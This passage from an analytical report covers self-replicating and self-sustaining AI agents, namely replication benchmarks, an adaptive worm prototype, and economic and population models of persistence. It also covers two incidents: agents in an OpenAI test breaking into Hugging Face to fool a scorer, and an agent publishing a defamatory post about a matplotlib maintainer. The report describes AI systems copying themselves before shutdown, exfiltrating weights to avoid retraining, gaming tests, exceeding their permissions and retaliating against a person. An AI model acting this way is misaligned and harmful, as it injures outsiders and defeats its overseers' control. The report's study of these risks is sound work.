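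Because the condition concerns an average, an agent that expects to make a small profit over a year can meet it and still run out of money in a bad week, so it also needs reserves. The formula counts revenue from any source, including Truth Terminal's $50,000 gift, a memecoin or fraud. Automaton's second law is stricter and allows only honest work that people choose to pay for.

### The persistence condition

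At Level 3 the important question is whether copies appear faster than people remove them. Qu and colleagues write this as

rate of new copies > rate of removals.

Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 copies of an agent. Each day the number of new copies equals 10 percent of the current population, while investigators and hosting companies remove 12 percent. The population shrinks by about 2 percent a day and halves in about 35 days (ln 2 / 0.02). If removals fall to 8 percent, it grows by 2 percent a day and doubles in about the same time.

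So a small change in enforcement can decide whether the problem grows or shrinks. But if enforcement is only slightly ahead, the problem shrinks slowly. Bringing 1,000 copies down to one would take almost a year at 12 percent and about ten weeks at 20 percent.

The two conditions are connected because a copy costs money. An agent that makes a profit of $1 a day and needs $10 to set up a copy can afford one every ten days, which is the 10 percent rate in the example. Raising its costs by 30 cents a day would cut that rate to 7 percent. With removals at 8 percent, a population that had been growing would then begin to shrink, even if removals did not increase. Qu and colleagues suggest economic frictions of this kind for fully automated customers.

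Two assumptions in this arithmetic favour the agent. The first is that each copy is removed separately, although one hosting company might delete hundreds at once. The second is that copies stop only when someone removes them. Fortune Cat started more than one child an hour, and by its account they failed because of network faults, time limits and lack of money. To survive, an agent has to make copies faster than it loses them to both these failures and any regulator.

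Chance also matters when there are few copies. Suppose each copy independently has a 10 percent chance per day of producing another and an 8 percent chance of being removed. The condition holds, yet a line that starts with one copy has an 80 percent chance of eventually dying out. For a line that starts with ten, the figure is about 11 percent, which is a strong reason to act early.

### How feasible this is

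Qu and colleagues doubt that present agents can meet even the first condition for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, on which an agent completed only 2.5 percent of the work to a professional standard. That was the state of the art in 2025 and should not be used to judge agents in late 2026. They also could find no thorough benchmark that measured both an agent's income and its costs, a reason that has held up better. An agent that completes more jobs may still lose money on each one, so a higher success rate alone would not show that it could support itself.

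They nevertheless expect such agents to appear. They argue that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, and that cheaper models will widen the range of work that pays. They also argue that controls by cloud companies and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are but could not prevent them. That is probably true, but they concede more than they seem to notice. By their own persistence condition, whether a few agents soon disappear or a population grows depends on such controls. They reply that even a few could do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. Whether agents can copy themselves onto other machines needs to be tested directly.

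### What the model leaves out about goals

To make the risks easier to analyse, Qu and colleagues assume in their model that a developer sets an agent's top-level goal, such as making money or staying in operation, and that the agent never rewrites it. They say that agents able to change their own top-level goals would raise different problems, which researchers understand poorly.

An agent with a fixed goal can still choose how to pursue it. They warn that an agent seeking steady income may discover that spam or phishing pays better than legitimate work and drift towards it, though nobody designed it to. Training can make this less likely, but they do not expect it to rule this out. The developer in such a case chose only the goal but, as with Matthias's lift, could foresee the kind of harm, if not the particular act, so the responsibility gap is narrower than it looks.

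Automaton already weakens the assumption. The creator writes the first automaton's genesis prompt, but that automaton's language model writes its child's, so a grandchild's instructions are two steps removed from anything a person wrote. The constitution stays the same across generations, but it mainly limits what an automaton may do. Beyond the requirement to earn a living, it contains little about what goals the agent should pursue.

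### Why people build them

Even if these agents mostly lose money, people have other reasons to build them. Hu and colleagues interviewed founders, developers and other experts who work on agents that run on blockchains and sealed processors. They found that people built the agents for decentralisation, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership, even though the models remained unreliable. The interviewees ranged from enthusiasts to critics who worried about unpredictable behaviour and a lack of accountability.

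Some supporters like these agents mainly because they have no human operator. A person who manages a community's money can steal it or favour friends, and an agent that nobody can interfere with seems to remove that danger. Hu and colleagues link this to an ideal they call "intelligence as commons", in which an AI system serves a community without belonging to any one company. But Truth Terminal attracted the same kind of trust while Andy Ayrey was choosing among its outputs, so people may trust an agent for an independence it does not have. Because tamper-proofing also protects an agent's bad decisions, Hu and colleagues recommend flexible fail-safes, which reintroduce human intervention.

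Qu and colleagues also describe commercial motives. A developer whose agent depends on one platform can lose the whole business if the platform suspends its account, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a better investment. Some developers may also release agents to see what happens, as the creators of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web did with their inventions.

These motives affect who would answer for harm, because they influence where an agent's money goes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. All the copies can share a wallet with the developer, who can restrain them by withdrawing the funds. Each copy can have its own wallet and send part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Or each copy can keep everything it earns, as the children of an automaton do, which leaves the developer with neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear early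 because they pay the developer. If they are right, the first agents that actually support themselves will usually leave a trail of payments to a person who profits from them.

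## Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

When an automaton copies itself, its language model stays on a provider's machines, and the provider can switch it off. An agent that also copied the model would escape that control. Since 2024 several research groups have tested whether agents can copy their models. Headlines about the results tend to merge three different things: copying files to another machine when told to, surviving on real machines whose owners want the software gone, and choosing to replicate when nobody has asked. Almost all the evidence is about the first.

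### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) counted a trial as successful if the agent created a separate, running copy with the same functions. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports success rates of 50 and 90 percent, respectively, over ten trials.

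In a later, larger Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 systems the same kind of task ten times each. The agents received no procedure to follow, but they already had access to the target device, which the researchers simulated on a single server. Eleven of the systems could copy themselves. Larger models did better, with success rising from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

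OpenAI and Google DeepMind had rated their own models as low risk on tasks of this sort. Pan and colleagues objected that the companies had not published enough about their harnesses, and released a harness of their own. The objection is reasonable, because a poor harness can make a capable model look harmless. But moving a working installation to a machine you can already access is routine system administration, which models of that period did fairly well.

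### The parts of the task

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the parts of replication separately. Its researchers Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters (its "weights") out of the developer's control, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. The researchers concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The models were good at obtaining computing power but weak at replicating onto it and keeping access.

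Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time would score above 50 percent. They also cite a later AISI report in which measured capability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

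That is a steep rise, but the 60 percent is a success rate on component tasks, not on producing a working copy. AISI cautions that an agent able to complete every component might still fail at the whole task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time will finish all ten in about 35 percent of attempts.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the steps together. In a single prompt, they told an agent to break into a named machine and install a working model and harness there. They had built the target with one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and had stored login details where an intruder could read them. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered questions.

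| Model running the agent | Released | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | not given | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

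The rise from 6 to 81 percent between models released nine months apart attracted most of the attention, but Claude did not copy itself in any of these runs. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers it controls, so Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents install a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, instead. The agents that ran on Qwen did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

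Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it hides how often the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and including those runs lowers its success rate to 15 percent. Refusals offer limited protection, because they depended on how the researchers worded the task, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The step-by-step results are more informative than the totals. All three Claude models took control of the target in nearly every run, including Opus 4, which did so in 36 runs out of 36. The older models failed later, when they had to move a very large model and get it running, so the newer models improved at a long and fiddly installation job. The test provides almost no evidence about whether newer models are better at breaking into a well-defended machine, because the oldest one already had the highest possible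 score on an undefended one.

Palisade also tested whether an agent's copies could go on to copy themselves, forming a chain. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to a Qwen agent on the first. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent and its successors had copied themselves to the other three. The researchers then stopped the experiment. This shows that a chain is possible but not that it is reliable. In laboratory runs where each copy had to launch the next agent itself, one Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts and another in 1 of 16.

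Each agent in the chain passed on the original prompt along with the model, so the last agent had the goal that Palisade had written for the first. The copies varied very little, so they were hardly digital organisms.

### A worm that chooses its attack

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype driven by a language model. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, set up an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They planted common real-world weaknesses in each machine, then released the worm on the network.

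In 15 week-long runs without human intervention, the worm found an average of 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the 33-machine network. The longest line of copies was seven generations. (Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but this seems to be a mistake, since 23.1 is 73.8 percent of the 31.3 weaknesses found and only 70 percent of the 33 machines.)

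The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. It ran the model on machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have cut it off. Automatons have to earn the cost of their servers, which seems to have stopped most of them. A worm avoids this obstacle by stealing its computing, so another copy costs it nothing, although the theft gives the machines' owners a good reason to remove it.

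Guan and colleagues left out features that would have hidden the worm, withheld the details of its harness and informed the Canadian government before publishing. They planted the network's weaknesses themselves, so the 62 percent can't be used to predict results on other networks.

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes another kind of worm, which spreads between AI agents. In controlled tests on OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, 63 percent of attacks succeeded across five language models. Such a worm does not need to carry a model because every agent it reaches already has one.

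### Anthropic's television boxes

The most widely reported claim came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on 12 October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on internet-connected consumer devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They did not claim that any model had done so.

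According to Zhou and Freeman, models of up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models can complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that level by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The end-of-2026 forecast covers only the simplified tests, so a small model could pass them on schedule and still fail in an ordinary home.

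The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly 1,000 words an hour. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to take over one more device (a made-up but not unreasonable figure) would take about three days. That fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a population of such agents would take days to double.

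The other experiment used eight simulated devices on a private network. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that one model spread another to all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had deliberately left the devices unlocked, and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile article, quotes them calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

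In a post quoted in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), Meta AI researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv pointed out that the capable model in this test ran on separate servers. He is right that this matters. GLM-5.2 directed the copying without running on the devices it reached. In the other experiment, the television boxes ran a model but copied nothing. Neither experiment therefore contained a complete replicator, which Anthropic accepts, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

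Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with the companies whose open-weight models it tested, and Meta competes with Anthropic. An independent repeat of the tests would be better evidence than either company's opinion. In Mediafax's report, Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes a sensible middle position, treating the scenario as a possibility that is worth studying but whose probability is unknown.

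### Whether agents choose to replicate

If an agent copies itself because a prompt told it to, this shows that it can, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues call these capability and propensity, and tested only capability. They note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

In other experiments, AI systems have copied themselves without being directly told to. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. In some runs, the agent copied itself before the shutdown. Air and colleagues cite a study in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

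These tests show that an agent can copy itself without being told to, but the researchers set up the situations to see whether copying would occur, so the percentages don't measure how often it would happen in normal use. Discussing a report by the AI evaluation group METR on the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Robert Wiblin explains that an agent might seize extra computing power because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. For an agent trained this way, another copy or another server may be a way to finish the job.

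### The sceptics' case

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told *The Guardian* that researchers were testing agents in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". He added, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. An intruder that moves 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine is very conspicuous.

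Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked the protections real companies use and that the prompt named the machine to attack. Relatively few servers on the internet have GPUs that can run these models, and the researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding such servers that an agent could reach and break into.

They reply to the point about monitoring by saying that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. But the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, few of which can have involved copying a 119-gigabyte model, so defenders might notice this kind much sooner.

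Their reply about the trend is stronger, and the sceptics' argument about file size will probably be the first to go out of date. Qwen3.6-27B needs one GPU and succeeded in 33 percent of runs, while an older, larger Qwen model needed two GPUs and succeeded in 19 percent. Zhou and Freeman got a model with only 9 billion parameters to set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware.

O'Reilly also observes that malware has been copying itself for decades. Worms without any AI have done enormous damage. Guan and colleagues cite WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, and NotPetya, which cost more than $10 billion the same year. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. An ordinary worm could even carry a language model that plays no part in the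 copying. Self-copying by an AI system is therefore not very significant by itself.

A language model may give a worm the ability to adapt. An older worm exploits a fixed list of weaknesses, so people can stop it by repairing them. The prototype by Guan and colleagues worked out an attack for each machine. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. On that evidence, O'Reilly's comparison is fair for copying but leaves out adaptation, which would make such a worm harder to stop.

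### What a large population would need

To survive in the real world, an AI system would have to do more than copy itself once. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024) considered agents that no person or organisation controls, which would have to acquire resources, multiply and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to their growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

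"No decisive barrier" is a claim about what is possible, and METR did not treat the danger as its most urgent concern. Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, reports that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of agents. Even so, METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on measuring general autonomy and adaptability. That seems reasonable, because an agent that can't handle unexpected problems won't keep running for long, however well it copies files.

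METR's more recent report, which Wiblin discussed in May 2026, concerns agents running without permission inside AI companies. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, apparently describing the same report, says the researchers saw no cause for alarm yet, partly because they doubted that any of the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale. They reached that view before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, and it does not directly address whether a population of agents could survive outside AI companies.

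### Whether there is a safety problem now

The immediate problem is that people can misuse these agents. Every model that completed the chain in Palisade's test is available to anyone, and the smaller ones run on hardware that rents for a dollar or two an hour. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of attack than about AI getting out of control. The tests support that view, because agents mostly did these things when someone told them to, as a criminal would.

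The evidence that AI systems could form a self-sustaining population is much weaker. None of these tests put an agent on defended machines whose owners were trying to remove it, and none showed an agent trying to spread in a situation that researchers had not arranged. A forecast that small models will soon pass simplified tests does not fill either gap, but it is a reason to secure cheap devices now, since their owners may keep using them for years and rarely update them.

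If a criminal released an adaptive worm, it would be clear in principle who had set its goal and who was to blame. But Guan and colleagues stress that their worm has no single point of control whose removal would halt it, so even a person who regretted releasing one might be unable to stop it. Criminals also try to avoid being identified, so it might be hard to hold anyone responsible. A worm could therefore produce both an incapacitation gap and an accountability gap.

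## Two incidents in which agents had owners: Hugging Face and matplotlib

A worm like that might have no off switch, and its author might be in hiding. In two incidents in 2026, agents harmed outsiders even though their owners could have switched them off. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In February, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code.

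### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, to find out what the models could do. It ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other.

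OpenAI's tests included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some of them probably have no solution. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but agents that were given one kept looking for another way to pass. On 8 July, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of all the tasks in the tests but 93 percent of those discussed on the board.

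About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They took control of parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

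### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating by agents looking for the solutions online. METR's investigators studied the agents' written reasoning and disagreed. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

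They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR's explanation is more convincing, since an agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it. Its own weakness is that the investigators, with six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They write that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that they cannot rule out that it misled them.

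Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be right, but METR's findings contradict Fortune's further claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. METR found agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that joined because it would help the others. Platformer notes that METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

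### Who set the goal, and who chose the means

OpenAI gave each agent the goal of passing its task and told it to use only the specified weakness, but training had worked against that restriction. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common as training went on.

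The agents also got goals from one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. By then they were trying to find a way of cheating that would work for everybody, a project that no person had given them.

This part of the case comes closest to a responsibility gap, because nobody at OpenAI foresaw or directed the project. But OpenAI chose the conditions that produced it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were less than 1 percent as likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial coding product. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, so an outside group should repeat the experiment. If the result holds, OpenAI had a much safer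 arrangement available.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI could also have foreseen this kind of incident. On 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

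Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and informed law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company could tell an autonomous agent had done it, but not which model the agent ran on.

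OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about agents inside its own systems, and by 20 July it had found credentials that matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down work on that family of models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version in that family still running.

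OpenAI had the technology and the authority to stop its agents. For most of the attack, it did not know there was anything to stop. Staff had investigated a related run in June and judged it safe to continue.

### Rogue but not self-sovereign

These agents were rogue, since they did what their principal had forbidden. But they were not self-sovereign, as the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional explains, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and the agents neither copied those weights nor tried to obtain replacement computing power. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged the machines. The agents ran commands on other people's computers, but the models issuing the commands never moved. In the scheme of Qu and colleagues, they belong at Level 1, with OpenAI paying for everything.

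No model copied itself, but information outlasted the agents that produced it. An early agent on the board handed its notes to a newer one that had more time left. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service. Ending a run did not erase what its agents had learned, so OpenAI had to clean out or rebuild the systems where they had stored it.

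Hyperdimensional also argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. The incident only partly supports this. It shows that agents can break into a company that did not expect them, but the prediction requires agents to secure their own computing power, and these agents made no recorded attempt to do so.

### Who answered for the break-in

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he wanted "radical transparency" instead of a lawsuit. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Delangue asked for the complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. It later showed more than a thousand transcripts to METR and the safety group Redwood Research,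 which was less open than publishing them but more open than an internal investigation.

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, quotes the state's claim that the hack was "entirely foreseeable". TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision.

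The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. In one episode, on 20 September, OpenAI allegedly detected an agent's escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. If that is true, the company could by then detect an escape quickly but still did not stop the run promptly.

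As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on these claims or imposed a penalty. California wants an injunction and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, roughly the value of the free model access that METR used up while investigating the attack. A court might count violations quite differently. An injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

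### A rejected contribution

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free Python software library for drawing charts. On 9 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a change to its code. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor speed improvement, in response to a request labelled as a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the proposal. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it.

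The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name, included some invented facts, and accused him of acting out of insecurity. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his.

The news site Ars Technica made things worse by publishing an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and those involved had reputations to protect. By contrast, nobody had yet come forward as the agent's owner.

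### An owner without a name

The operator came forward in mid-February, but only anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the agent a "social experiment". Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply itself, without asking the operator. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and says they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post.

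OpenClaw agents have a file that describes their personality. Rathbun's file included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. Under the heading of the only real rule, the agent was instructed not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The goal of fixing bugs came from the operator, but the aggressive manner may have come from the operator, the agent's own revisions, or both.

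Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. Part of his evidence is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against an order, because the operator could have sent a message at any time and nobody outside has seen the logs.

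Even if the operator's account is accurate, it is doubtful that this agent was rogue, because telling an agent to "respond how you want" authorises a great deal. The Hugging Face agents broke an explicit rule, whereas Rathbun had been given hardly any rules.

The operator could switch the agent off, although the agent's account later posted a comment arguing that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be switched off, and the account soon went quiet. There was no incapacitation gap, but the accountability gap remains, because an anonymous confession gives an injured person nobody to sue. The companies that supplied the models could not easily have helped either, because the operator had switched between several companies' models and no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

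### What six projects had written down

After the incident, *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source projects and foundations. It scored each from 0 to 5 on six topics and added up the scores.

| Organisation | Rule for agents with no human contributor | Total score (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Yes, a ban | 20 |
| matplotlib | Yes, a ban | 18 |
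| OpenInfra | No | 18 |
| SymPy | No | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | No | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | No | 7 |

The totals are a poor guide to how well a project could deal with an agent like Rathbun. OpenInfra ties with matplotlib because it has detailed rules on labelling and copyright, but like three of the others, it assumes that every contribution has a human contributor. Manita and Amari also acknowledge that independent coders have not checked their scores.

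That assumption caused a problem for SymPy, a mathematics library. Rathbun submitted code there too, a few weeks after the project adopted a policy on people who use AI tools. SymPy's developers recognised the account and flagged the submission, but a message on their mailing list pointed out that in the agent's case "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment to the policy the next day, so he is not a neutral observer of what followed. The project closed his proposal without adopting it, and the policy still had that gap on 7 May.

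LLVM, which makes tools for building other software, has the most demanding test. Contributors must be able to answer questions about their code during review, which requires a person who understands it. Matplotlib bans agents from interacting with the project directly and warns that it may report offenders to the hosting site GitHub. The ban kept the agent's code out but could not protect Shambaugh, because the agent retaliated on a blog that matplotlib did not control. Manita and Amari write that neither the projects' policies nor the AI regulations they examined deal with this kind of retaliation, but they did not examine defamation law.

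They also found that no policy limits how many submissions reviewers receive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated reports pushed the volume to about eight times the normal rate. An owner who runs an agent cheaply can create a lot of work for volunteers, even if the agent never attacks anybody.

### The known owner and the hidden one

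Neither owner had given an agent a harmful goal. OpenAI wanted a measurement, and Rathbun's operator wanted bugs fixed. The trouble started when an agent met an unsolvable task in one case and a refusal in the other. A rule about which goals people may give their agents would not have prevented either incident. Restricting what the agents could do without approval would have been more useful, for example by requiring Rathbun's operator to read its posts before they were published.

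If the owners' accounts are true, neither intended the methods their agents used. Both still look careless. OpenAI wrote a clear rule and then ignored evidence that its agents were breaking out of their limits. Rathbun's operator gave the agent almost no rules and told it not to ask. Whether either kind of carelessness makes an owner liable depends on liability law.

The consequences have been unequal. OpenAI has had to stop work on a family of models, open its records to outsiders and defend itself against a state. Rathbun's operator, as far as anyone knows, has lost only the experiment. This is partly because OpenAI did much more damage, and partly because the operator has not been publicly identified. Shambaugh has a few clues to the operator's location and background, but has declined to publish them because he does not want a witch hunt.

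For five days Hugging Face was in a similar position. Its investigators had found a trace of OpenAI's systems, but they did not publicly link the attack to OpenAI until the company had checked its own records and told them. In both incidents, the injured party learned about the owner largely because the owner chose to speak. A scheme that tied every agent to a registered owner would make disclosure depend less on the owner's choice, at least for owners who registered.

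## Goals that no designer chose: evolvable AI and societies of digital life forms

A register can identify the person who gave an agent its goal, but that helps less if the goal has since changed. If agents copy themselves for many generations, with small differences between copies, their behaviour may depend more on which copies spread than on any instruction. Of the four ways an agent can acquire a goal, only selection can work even when nobody wants the result.

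### Copying, variation and selection

In April 2026 two Hungarian evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. Evolution needs only copies with inherited differences that affect how many further copies each one leaves, so it doesn't require genes or high intelligence. *Evolvable AI* therefore suggests that AI able to evolve greater complexity may be a more important milestone than AI that matches people.

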